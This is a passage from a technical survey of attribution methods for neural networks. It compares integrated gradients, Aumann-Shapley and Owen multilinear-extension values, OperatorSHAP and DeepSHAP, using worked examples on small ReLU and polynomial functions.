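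$$\phi_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(tx_1,\dots,tx_n)\,dt.$$

### From costs to networks

To apply the formula to a network $f$, replace each customer's demand by the feature's change from its reference value. The result is integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. To link this to the ordinary Shapley value, Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. Each ordering of the players is a walk from $x'$ to $x$ through a grid. As $m$ grows, the random walks concentrate around the straight line, and for a smooth function the sum of the Shapley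 values of a feature's steps converges to its integrated gradient.

Efficiency follows from the gradient theorem. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)=\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The argument also works for a ReLU network if the line crosses the network's bends only at isolated points, since one can integrate over each straight piece separately.

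In function A, the gradient is (0, 0) for the first third of the line and (1, 1) for the rest. The attributions are therefore $2\times\tfrac23=\tfrac43$ and $1\times\tfrac23=\tfrac23$, as in the water example. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points. With the midpoints of ten equal segments, seven points lie beyond the bend, so the estimate is (1.4, 0.7), which sums to 2.1. Fifty midpoints give (1.32, 0.66), which sums to 1.98. The difference between this sum and the true change of 2 is a useful check on the numerical integration. It does not measure the distance from the Shapley values, which differ from even the exact integral by 1/6 for each feature.

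DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave the same answer for function A. Rescale and integrated gradients always agree on a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum, because the average slope of a ReLU along the line is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes Rescale as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

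Integrated gradients and Rescale can differ when layers are stacked, as in function B. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), the inner ReLU turns on at $\alpha=1/3$, but the outer one stays off until $\alpha=1/2$. After that the gradient is (2, −1). The integrated gradients attributions are therefore $3\times2\times\tfrac12=3$ and $2\times(-1)\times\tfrac12=-1$, whereas Rescale gives (4, −2).

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions, (1.5, −0.5), for the two equivalent networks that received different attributions from Rescale. Sundararajan and colleagues emphasized that the method needs no changes to the network and only a few calls to the standard gradient operation. They applied it to image, text and chemistry models.

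### Owen's multilinear extension

The attributions for function B equal its Shapley values, but those for function A do not. The *multilinear extension*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, explains both results.

Suppose each feature $i$ is present with probability $q_i$, independently of the others. The expected value of the resulting coalition is

$$F(q_1,\dots,q_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}q_i\Big)\Big(\prod_{j\notin S}(1-q_j)\Big)v(S).$$

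This function is linear in each $q_i$ separately, hence its name. Owen showed that integrating its gradient along the diagonal gives the exact Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

To see why, let each feature arrive at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so that all orderings are equally likely. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already there with probability $t$. The expected contribution of feature $i$ is the expected value with it minus the expected value without it. Because $F$ is linear in $q_i$, this difference is the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to $q_i$ at $(t,\dots,t)$. Averaging over the arrival time gives the Shapley value.

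Integrated gradients has the same form, with a different function in place of $F$. Let $G(q)$ be the network's output when each feature has moved a fraction $q_i$ of the way from its reference value to its actual value. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial q_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The two functions are equal when every $q_i$ is 0 or 1. Otherwise, $F$ averages the network's outputs over inputs whose features are each either fully switched or not switched, while $G$ is the output for one intermediate input. Halfway along the diagonal of function A, $F$ is the average of the outputs 0, 1, 0 and 2, which is 0.75. $G$ is the output at (1, 0.5), which is 0.5.

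For function A, the formula gives $F=q_1+q_1q_2$. Its gradient on the diagonal is $(1+t,\ t)$, which integrates to the Shapley values (1.5, 0.5). For function B, $F=4q_1-2q_1q_2$, and its gradient on the diagonal, $(4-2t,\ -2t)$, integrates to (3, −1). The gradient of $G$ for function B is different, (0, 0) up to $t=1/2$ and (6, −2) afterwards, but it has the same integral as the gradient of $F$.

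Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree at (3, 2) only by coincidence. For an input $(3,c)$ with $c$ between 0 and 4, the same calculation gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of $-c/2$. Integrated gradients multiplies $-c$ by the fraction of the line on which the outer ReLU is on, which gives $-c\,\frac{4-c}{6-c}$. The fraction equals one half only at $c=2$. At $c=1$, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ an attribution of −0.6 instead of −0.5, and at $c=3$ it gives −1 instead of −1.5.

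The two methods always agree on multilinear functions, such as $x_1x_2+3x_3$, in which no feature is raised to a power above one. For such a function, $G$ is also linear in each $q_i$. Only one multilinear function can take a given set of values at the corners, so $F$ and $G$ are identical.

### Powers and shares

The simplest function on which integrated gradients and Shapley values differ is $x_1^2x_2$. On the straight line from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), its gradient at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $(2\alpha^2,\ \alpha^2)$. Integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives attributions of (2/3, 1/3). The output is 0 unless both features are present, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

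One can watch one answer turn into the other by cutting each feature into $m$ steps, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's grid. The total Shapley value of the steps belonging to $x_1$ is

$$\frac23-\frac{1}{6m}.$$

With $m=1$ this is the ordinary value of 1/2. It is about 0.58 with two steps and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the steps become infinitesimal.

Deng and colleagues derive the general rule by writing the function as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the feature changes. Take one term of this sum,

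$$c\,\Delta_1^{k_1}\Delta_2^{k_2}\cdots\Delta_n^{k_n},\qquad K=k_1+\dots+k_n,$$

where $\Delta_i=x_i-x_i'$. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the term's derivative with respect to feature $i$, multiplied by $\Delta_i$, is $k_it^{K-1}$ times the full term. Integrating over $t$ shows that integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the share $k_i/K$. The Shapley value ignores the powers. The term is zero unless every feature in it is present, so all those features receive equal shares. For $x_1x_2x_3^2$, integrated gradients gives shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while the Shapley shares are all 1/3.

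Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1). Expanding the cube shows where their figures come from:

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients to $x_1$, $x_2$ | Shapley to $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125, 0 | 125, 0 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 50, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 5, 10 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total | 216 | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |

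The rule also implies that integrated gradients gives exact Shapley values for every quadratic function. Both methods give all of $\Delta_i^2$ to feature $i$ and split $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ equally between features $i$ and $j$. They first differ in third-order terms, so in a smooth network the gap between them shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance between the input and the reference when the two are close.

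A ReLU has no Taylor series at its bend, so Deng and colleagues replace it with *softplus*, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* supports this substitution by showing that integrated gradients for ReLU and max networks coincides with integrated gradients for softplus approximations to them. But the more sharply a softplus bends, the smaller the region around the bend in which its Taylor series converges. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining why the methods disagree on ReLU networks than for predicting how much they disagree.

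### The smaller of two inputs

The disagreement is largest for functions such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$. Along the straight line from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller value, so the gradient is (1, 0) and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) because neither feature can raise the minimum alone.

Sundararajan and Najmi find the first answer reasonable if one regards the smaller input as the critical one, but they do not think either interpretation is clearly better. In their example, they report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the input (5, 1). These figures are wrong, because their definition gives 1/2 each. They would be correct if an absent variable dropped out of the minimum instead of taking the value 0.

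(1, 0) is the better answer for someone who wants to know what currently limits the output, but it is less stable. If $x_2$ falls from 3 to just below 1, the output barely changes, but the attributions switch from (1, 0) to almost exactly (0, 1), while the Shapley values stay near (1/2, 1/2).

At exactly (1, 1), the whole line lies on the bend, where the gradient does not exist, so the result depends on the software. Libraries usually set the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0. Then a network that computes the minimum as $x_1-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ gives (1, 0), while one that computes it as $x_2-\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$ gives (0, 1), so implementation invariance fails on this line. Replacing the ReLU with softplus restores it, and both networks then give the two inputs equal attributions.

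### An answer in its own right

Integrated gradients can be treated as a method in its own right rather than as an approximation. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that four properties uniquely determine the Shapley value when players are only present or absent, but that infinitely many methods have those properties when inputs are continuous. Choosing one method therefore requires further axioms.

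They list three that both methods satisfy, namely linearity, symmetry and the null-player property, and a fourth, *affine scale invariance*, under which attributions don't change if one converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. One more axiom then decides between the methods:

- *Demand monotonicity* leads to baseline Shapley values. If a function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution.
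- *Proportionality* leads to integrated gradients. If a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the reference is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the inputs.

Each method violates the other's axiom. The minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ never falls as $x_1$ rises, yet moving from (1, 3) to (4, 3) lowers the integrated gradient of $x_1$ from 1 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Function A depends only on $x_1+x_2$, but its Shapley values are in the ratio 3 to 1 when its inputs are in the ratio 2 to 1.

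Sundararajan and Najmi prove these characterizations by turning the attribution problem into a pair of cost-sharing problems. They shift each feature so that its reference value is zero, and flip its sign if its shifted actual value is negative. They then add a linear function steep enough to make the sum of the network and that function non-decreasing in every feature. The network equals this sum minus the linear function, and both are valid cost functions, so known cost-sharing theorems carry over by linearity. The proof requires bounded derivatives and some technical conditions.

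The 2017 paper also claimed uniqueness for integrated gradients, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gives replacement uniqueness results, one of which combines linearity, efficiency and the null-player property with an axiom called symmetric monotonicity.

How much such theorems prove depends on whether one accepts their axioms. Proportionality is a strong assumption because, combined with affine scale invariance, it requires an attribution method to divide credit in proportion to the weighted inputs in every single-neuron network with a zero reference. This rules out the Shapley values of function A. Demand monotonicity is easier to defend in lending, for instance, where it would be strange if a further missed payment reduced the blame assigned to missed payments.

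Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue the other side with an example from the same field. A lender can record the same information about late payments as a short-overdue count and a long-overdue count, or as a total and a long-overdue count. Their example model applies a sigmoid to $-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the short-overdue and long-overdue counts and $x_3$ is income. For the input (0, 40, 20) and a reference of zero, baseline Shapley values attribute about 1/2 of the output to late payments under the first way of recording them and about 2/3 under the second. The share rises because the second way has three features that can each raise the output to almost 1 without the others. Integrated gradients attributes 0.8 to late payments both times.

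The two methods also evaluate the network at different artificial inputs. For an image with a black reference, integrated gradients uses darker copies of the image. Baseline Shapley values use images in which some pixels are black and the rest unchanged, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. Baseline Shapley values can be the more realistic choice for tabular data, because the straight line that integrated gradients follows passes through values such as 0.5 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Integrated gradients also needs a differentiable model, so it does not work for ensembles of decision trees.

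### When one feature matters on its own

The argument is different if the aim is to estimate ordinary Shapley values. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) note that the Aumann–Shapley value assumes each player contributes a negligible amount. They doubt that this holds for networks with a limited number of features, some of which matter a great deal individually.

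The multilinear extension shows the assumption's effect. It switches each feature on with probability $t$, and the average weighted sum entering a first-layer neuron equals the sum at the corresponding point on the integrated-gradients line. If the sum consists of many small, similar contributions, it usually stays close to this average, and the network behaves much as it does on the line. If a few contributions dominate, the sum varies widely. In function A at $t=0.3$, the sum on the line is −0.1, so the ReLU is off. With random switching, the ReLU is on whenever $x_1$ is present, which is 30 percent of the time.

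A large number of inputs therefore does not guarantee that integrated gradients will be close to Shapley values. Adding 782 irrelevant pixels to function A leaves both unchanged. Averaging over many reference inputs, as expected gradients does, also does not remove the difference in general, because it averages the error for each reference along with the attributions.

Ancona and colleagues also claim that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity, the null-player property and continuity, where continuity means that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical attributions. This is too strong, because for smooth functions integrated gradients also satisfies all five properties, and its attributions for $x_1^2x_2$ differ from the Shapley values. In ReLU networks, however, integrated gradients can violate continuity, as the jump in the minimum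 example shows.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, try to bring integrated gradients closer to the Shapley value. They regard the straight line as skipping the on-off combinations of features that the Shapley value uses. Their method starts some of the lines at inputs in which a random coalition of features already has its actual values, then averages the integrated gradients from all the starting points. They aim to get the relative sizes of the attributions right rather than their totals, and report that the results closely follow Shapley values in a simulated maze.

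The method does less well on the two-feature examples. Averaged over all the coalitions it can draw, it gives (0.75, 0.25) for the minimum at (1, 3), halfway between integrated gradients and the Shapley values. For function A it gives (7/6, 7/12), which has the same 2-to-1 ratio as integrated gradients and sums to 1.75 instead of 2.

### Inputs that really are continuous

The input to some networks is naturally described as infinitely many small players. A *neural operator* is a network that maps one function to another, such as the temperature along a rod now to the temperature along it a minute later. Engineers use neural operators as a faster alternative to solving the differential equations of physics. The same network can take a temperature profile measured at 128 points or at 1,024.

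Ordinary Shapley values depend on the grid's resolution because each measurement point is a player, so doubling the number of points shrinks each point's share. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns an attribution density to the whole space. Integrating this density over a region gives the region's attribution, however fine the grid.

Not every game with infinitely many players has an Aumann–Shapley value, so they first construct one that does. They cover the space with smooth, overlapping bumps $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ that sum to 1 everywhere. Let $\mu_i(S)$ be the fraction of bump $i$ that lies inside region $S$, $\bar u$ the reference function, and $h$ the difference between the actual input function and $\bar u$. If $f$ is the network's output at one chosen location, the value of the region is

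$$v(S)=f\Big(\bar u+\sum_{i=1}^m\mu_i(S)\,\eta_ih\Big)-f(\bar u).$$

A region that covers half of a bump adds half of the input change there. When $f$ is smooth, the value of this game exists and is unique. It assigns to a region $S$ the sum of all the bumps' integrated gradients, each weighted by $\mu_i(S)$. The negligible-player assumption holds because a tiny region can only change a bump's strength by a tiny amount.

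Computing the density from scratch for every prediction would be slow, so Stiller and colleagues train a second neural operator to produce it. During training, they draw random coalitions of grid cells, evaluate $v$, and adjust the second network until its density integrates to the right value over each coalition. They rely on a theorem that ordinary Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value as the grid gets finer. They acknowledge that the theorem covers one fixed set of bumps, while the training uses a different set at each resolution. In an example with Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the ordinary Shapley values, rescaled for the number of players, approach the learned density as the grid grows from 32 to 128 points.

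They then compared attributions with a reference computed by a sampling-based method, usually from 300,000 evaluations per explained location. On Burgers' equation with 64 grid points, the median correlation with the reference was 0.999 for integrated gradients and 0.995 for OperatorSHAP. On a two-dimensional shallow-water model, also with 64 points, it was 0.729 for integrated gradients and 0.996 for OperatorSHAP. Integrated gradients did about as well as OperatorSHAP on most of the equations. Stiller and colleagues attribute this to the games being close to additive. In such games, regions interact little, so the two methods give similar attributions.

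The results changed when the output was a yes-or-no decision about whether the prediction was closer to its actual value than to its reference value. Such an output has zero gradient except where it jumps, so integrated gradients assigned zero to every region. The efficiency of integrated gradients depends on the gradient theorem, which requires a continuous output. OperatorSHAP needs only the network's outputs, so its correlation with the reference was still 0.990 on Burgers' equation and 0.992 on shallow water.

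OperatorSHAP is fast only after training, so it saves time overall only after roughly 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaces. Stiller and colleagues also tested it on equations whose correct densities they could calculate by hand. For the heat equation, the learned density matched the formula. The advection equation moves a profile at constant speed, so the output at a location should depend only on the point the material came from. The learned density had a peak at that point, but one version had an even larger peak at the output location itself. This second peak came from the network being explained rather than from the equation, because the network had connections that passed the input at that location straight to the output.

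## DeepSHAP and its two assumptions (2017)

DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values for the separate steps of a network. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington proposed it in 2017 as part of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that treats several attribution methods as estimates of the same quantity. Unlike integrated gradients, DeepSHAP is meant to estimate ordinary Shapley values. Its derivation assumes that the input features are independent and that the network is linear. Trained networks rarely satisfy either assumption, and each causes different errors when it fails.

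### DeepLIFT as a linearized network

The idea goes back to a short 2016 paper by Lundberg and Lee, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They defined "expectation Shapley values", in which a coalition's value is the model's expected output given the features in it, and observed that DeepLIFT's attributions are the expectation Shapley values of a linearized version of the network.

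Function A, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, illustrates this. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the Rescale rule gives the ReLU a slope of 2/3. This amounts to replacing function A with the linear function $\tfrac23(x_1+x_2)$, which has the same output at both points. The Shapley values of the replacement are 4/3 and 2/3, exactly the attributions that Rescale gives.

Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's rules for choosing slopes "intuitive, but arbitrary". They suggested deriving the slopes from the Shapley values of each type of component. This changes nothing for weighted sums and ReLUs, but it divides credit differently among the inputs to a maximum.

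### From conditional expectations to one reference input

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the suggestion into a method. They define SHAP values with the conditional value function and then simplify it twice:

$$\begin{aligned}v(S)&=\mathbb{E}_z[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]\\&\approx\mathbb{E}_z[f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})]&&\text{if the features are independent}\\&\approx f(x_S;\,\mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}])&&\text{if the model is linear.}\end{aligned}$$

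The first simplification replaces the conditional value function with the marginal one, which equals it when the features are independent. The second evaluates the model once per coalition, at the average input, instead of averaging the model's outputs over many inputs. This gives the same value when the model is linear. Together, the two simplifications produce a baseline value function whose reference input is the mean of the data.

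If the background distribution is again half (0, 0) and half (2, 1), the mean input is (1, 0.5), and both steps change the answer for function A at (2, 1).

| Value function | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| After assuming independence | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| After assuming linearity | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0.5) |

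The last row also has a different total, 1.5, because its attributions sum to the difference between the output, 2, and the output at the mean input, 0.5, instead of the mean output, 1.

DeepLIFT requires a single reference input, and the last value function provides one, so Lundberg and Lee interpret DeepLIFT's reference as the mean input. This interpretation fits some earlier uses of DeepLIFT better than others. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the expected frequencies of the four letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) at every position, which is a mean input but not a possible DNA sequence. For handwritten digits, they used an all-black image, which is not the mean.

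*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) later described the mean reference as a problem in the original formulation and replaced it with many reference inputs. This removes the error in the last row of the table, but DeepSHAP still relies on a second linearity assumption when it combines the components.

### Multipliers from Shapley values

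Suppose the inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $h_j$, which feed the output $f$. DeepSHAP first treats the last step as a small game whose players are the hidden units, and each hidden unit as a game whose players are the inputs. It divides each player's Shapley value by that player's change to get DeepLIFT-style multipliers:

$$m_{h_jf}=\frac{\phi_j(f,h)}{h_j-\mathbb{E}[h_j]},\qquad m_{x_ih_j}=\frac{\phi_i(h_j,x)}{x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]}.$$

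It then combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule to get a multiplier $m_{x_if}$ for each input, and multiplies by the input change:

$$\phi_i(f,x)\approx m_{x_if}\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]).$$

Lundberg and Lee label this last step a linear approximation. The earlier steps are definitions.

DeepLIFT replaces the expected value of a hidden unit, $\mathbb{E}[h_j]$, with the unit's activation on the reference input. This substitution relies on linearity again, because that activation generally differs from the unit's average activation over the data. In the example above, the ReLU's average output is 1, while its output at the mean input is 0.5. Implementations use the reference activations because the attributions sum to the change in output only if every step uses activations from the same reference run.

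For a fully linear network, the chain rule is exact. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show this by following the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights times the input's change. These contributions add up to the input's change times the weight it would have if the layers were combined into a single weighted sum.

### Solving the components

The method is fast only if the Shapley values of each component are quick to compute. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights, as in DeepLIFT's Linear rule.

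An activation function with one input, $y=\sigma(z)$, is a game with one player. This player's Shapley value is the whole change in output, by efficiency, so the multiplier is $\Delta y/\Delta z$, the slope that Rescale uses. On a network made of weighted sums and one-input activations, DeepSHAP with a single reference is therefore the same as DeepLIFT with Rescale. Ancona and colleagues left DeepSHAP out of their experiments for this reason.

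A max-pooling layer outputs the largest of its $M$ inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues had listed max pooling as an open problem for DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, Max SHAP, sorts the inputs and computes how likely each is to raise the maximum as the inputs are added in random order. It takes on the order of $M^2$ steps, whereas enumeration takes $M2^M$.

Dividing the output into bands shows why this is possible. Suppose the inputs are 5, 4 and 0, each with a reference of 0. Either of the first two inputs can raise the maximum from 0 to 4, and whichever comes first does so, so they get 2 each. Only the first can raise it from 4 to 5. The Shapley values are (3, 2, 0). In general, with a common reference $x_{(0)}$ below all the inputs and the inputs sorted as $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(M)}$, the $k$-th smallest receives

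$$\phi_{(k)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{x_{(j)}-x_{(j-1)}}{M-j+1}.$$

A gradient-based rule would assign all 5 to the first input, because small changes in the others don't change the maximum.

The problem is harder when the inputs have different reference values. In the reviews of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* published by NeurIPS (2017), one reviewer gave a counterexample to the submitted algorithm. The example takes the maximum of two inputs, one with value 10 and reference 9, the other with value 6 and reference 0. The first input is always at least 9, so the second never affects the maximum, and the correct attributions are 1 and 0. The algorithm gave the second input 3. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues.

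The bands still work in such cases. If some input lies above a band both in its value and in its reference, the maximum always covers the band and no one receives credit for it. Otherwise, let $u$ inputs have their value above the band and their reference below it, and let $d$ inputs have the opposite. Each of the $u$ inputs receives the height of the band times

$$\frac{d!\,(u-1)!}{(u+d)!},$$

which is the probability that it comes after all $d$ inputs that can vacate the band and before the other inputs that can fill it. Each of the $d$ inputs receives the negative counterpart, with $u$ and $d$ exchanged. The $2M$ values and references create fewer than $2M$ bands, and each band concerns at most $M$ inputs, so the work again grows with $M^2$.

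**Product.** A product of two numbers has only four coalitions to evaluate. If the factors $a$ and $b$ have references $a'$ and $b'$, the change in the product is

$$ab-a'b'=b'\Delta a+a'\Delta b+\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The first term is what $a$ adds alone and the second is what $b$ adds alone. The third appears only when both have changed, so whichever factor enters second receives it, and averaging over the two orders gives each factor half:

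$$\phi_a=b'\Delta a+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b=\Delta a\,\frac{b+b'}{2}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues had suggested this averaging rule in 2016. If $a$ goes from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 1 to 2, the product $ab$ rises by 5. Changing only $a$ adds 2, changing only $b$ adds 1, and the interaction between them adds the other 2. The rule splits the interaction equally, so the attributions are 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.

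The chain rule can also be applied to components outside a neural network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) apply it to a neural network whose outputs feed an ensemble of decision trees, for which a fast algorithm computes exact Shapley values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* extends this to models that belong to different institutions. Suppose a bank's loan model attributes 12 percentage points of an approval probability to a credit score that is 60 points above its reference. Each point of the score then accounts for 0.2 percentage points. If the credit agency attributes 45 of the 60 score points to payment history, payment history receives 9 of the 12 percentage points. The bank and the agency must agree on a reference applicant, but neither has to show the other its model.

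### Why exact parts don't give an exact whole

DeepSHAP computes exact Shapley values for each of function A's two components, the weighted sum $z=x_1+x_2-1$ and the ReLU. But combining these results gives Rescale's attributions, (4/3, 2/3), instead of function A's Shapley values, (3/2, 1/2).

The ReLU's own game has only two coalitions, with $z=-1$ and $z=2$. The game for the whole function also includes the coalitions with one feature present, where $z$ is 1 or 0. Following the two orders shows which slopes each feature encounters:

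| Feature and position | Change in $z$ | Change in output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ second | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first | −1 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ second | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 |

The correct multiplier is 3/4 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, but DeepSHAP uses 2/3, the ReLU's slope over the whole range, for both. Choosing a different slope would not fix this, because no single number is correct for both features.

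The chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values, as Ancona and colleagues point out. It works for derivatives because the derivative of a composite function at a point depends only on the derivative of each step at the value it receives from the previous step. Shapley values depend on outputs at many coalitions, and the Shapley values of the first step are averages that don't preserve the intermediate value for each coalition.

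One remedy is to use larger components. Treating $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$ as one game instead of a sum followed by a ReLU gives the exact answer, but a neuron with $M$ inputs then has $2^M$ coalitions. Lundberg and Lee proposed doing this for components with few inputs, using a weighted regression over all coalitions. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that neurons can have thousands of inputs. DeepSHAP separates the sum from the activation because Shapley values for each piece take little compute, and this separation introduces the error on function A.

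DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule is a compromise that divides an activation's inputs into two groups and solves the activation together with that division. The 2019 paper by Chen, Lundberg and Lee introduces a variant called RevealCancel-Mean into its tests. The original rule separates the inputs at a contribution of zero, while the variant, judging by its name, separates them at the mean contribution. On function A, whose contributions to the sum are 2 and 1, a threshold at the mean would put the two features in different groups and give exactly (1.5, 0.5). The paper tests the variant on $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$, with a reference of zero and 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. The variant's average error was much smaller than Rescale's and somewhat smaller than the original RevealCancel's. A single neuron with four inputs is a favorable case, because errors can't compound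 through further layers.

Larger components do not fully solve the problem, because the same loss occurs wherever two components meet. The product $abc$ shows this without any ReLU. If all three factors go from 0 to 1, their Shapley values are 1/3 each. When a network computes $(ab)c$ and each product is solved exactly, the outer product gives 1/2 to $c$ and 1/2 to $ab$, and the inner product splits the latter half equally, so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). A network that computes $a(bc)$ gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Credit is divided first among the branches and then within each branch, so a factor's share depends on how the product is bracketed.

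This result conflicts with Lundberg and Lee's argument for using Shapley values. They prove that only Shapley values combine efficiency with two other properties, *missingness* (an absent feature receives zero) and *consistency*. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution must not be lower in the first model. Two networks that compute the same function have identical contributions, so consistency forces their attributions to be equal. DeepSHAP violates consistency because it gives different attributions for $(ab)c$ and $a(bc)$, so the theorem's justification for exact Shapley values doesn't extend to DeepSHAP's approximation.

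### When DeepSHAP is exact

The linearity assumption introduces no error under the condition that made the earlier one-pass methods exact. To derive this for DeepSHAP, let $x'$ be a fixed reference input, and let $x^S$ be the mixture that takes the features in $S$ from the input and the rest from the reference. Suppose the network consists of weighted sums and one-input activations, and each unit stays in the same linear region across all $2^n$ mixtures. A ReLU, for example, must be on for all of them or off for all of them.

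Each activation then acts on the mixtures as a straight line, $\sigma_j(z)=s_jz+t_j$. Substituting these lines into the network gives

$$f(x^S)=c+\sum_iw_i\,x_i^S,$$

where $w_i$ is the sum over all paths from input $i$ to the output of the product of the weights and slopes $s_j$ along the path. The Shapley values of this function are $w_i(x_i-x_i')$. The input and the reference are themselves two of the mixtures, so the slope that DeepSHAP computes between them is $s_j$ for every unit. Its chain rule adds up the same products over the same paths, so its attributions are also $w_i(x_i-x_i')$.

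Checking the condition doesn't require going through every mixture. A first-layer unit's smallest sum is its reference sum plus all the negative changes, and its largest is its reference sum plus all the positive changes. If both lie on the same side of the bend, the unit stays on that side for every mixture. If every first-layer unit passes this test, the sums in the second layer are linear in the original features, so the same test applies there, then in the third layer, and so on.

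In function A, the sum ranges from −1 to 2 for the reference (0, 0), so the ReLU switches. For the mean reference (1, 0.5), the sum ranges from 0.5 to 2, so the ReLU stays active and DeepSHAP gives the exact Shapley values for that reference, (1, 0.5), as in the last row of the earlier table. These still differ from the marginal Shapley values (0.75, 0.25), so the two uses of linearity are separate sources of error.

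The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A unit can switch without making DeepSHAP inexact if only one feature changes the unit's sum, because that feature then gets all the credit. DeepSHAP is therefore exact for $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2-1)$ and for any network that processes each feature in its own branch and adds the results. Symmetry can also make DeepSHAP correct. Function A switches on only when both features are present, and at the input (1, 1) both DeepSHAP and the Shapley value give each feature half of the output.

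Large image networks have many thousands of units, and some will almost certainly switch when the reference is distant, such as a black image. The condition then gives no guarantee, but the error isn't necessarily large. A unit that switches on only a few mixtures, or whose output has little influence later in the network, can change the attributions only slightly.

### What the independence assumption costs

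A linear model isolates the effect of assuming independence, since DeepSHAP's chain rule is exact for it. Take $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let the two features follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. DeepSHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of $w_1x_1$. In the conditional version, knowing $x_1$ shifts the expected value of the other feature to $\rho x_1$, so the coalition containing only $x_1$ has the value $w_1x_1+w_2\rho x_1$. Working through both orders gives

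$$\phi_1=w_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(w_2x_1-w_1x_2).$$

DeepSHAP misses the second term. If the model ignores $x_2$, with weights (1, 0), and the correlation is 0.9, the conditional Shapley values at the input (1, 1) are (0.55, 0.45), while DeepSHAP gives (1, 0). If both weights are 1, the term vanishes at (1, 1) and stays small wherever the two features have similar values. The gap is large when the model relies much more on one of two correlated features than on the other, and strong correlation alone is not enough to produce it.

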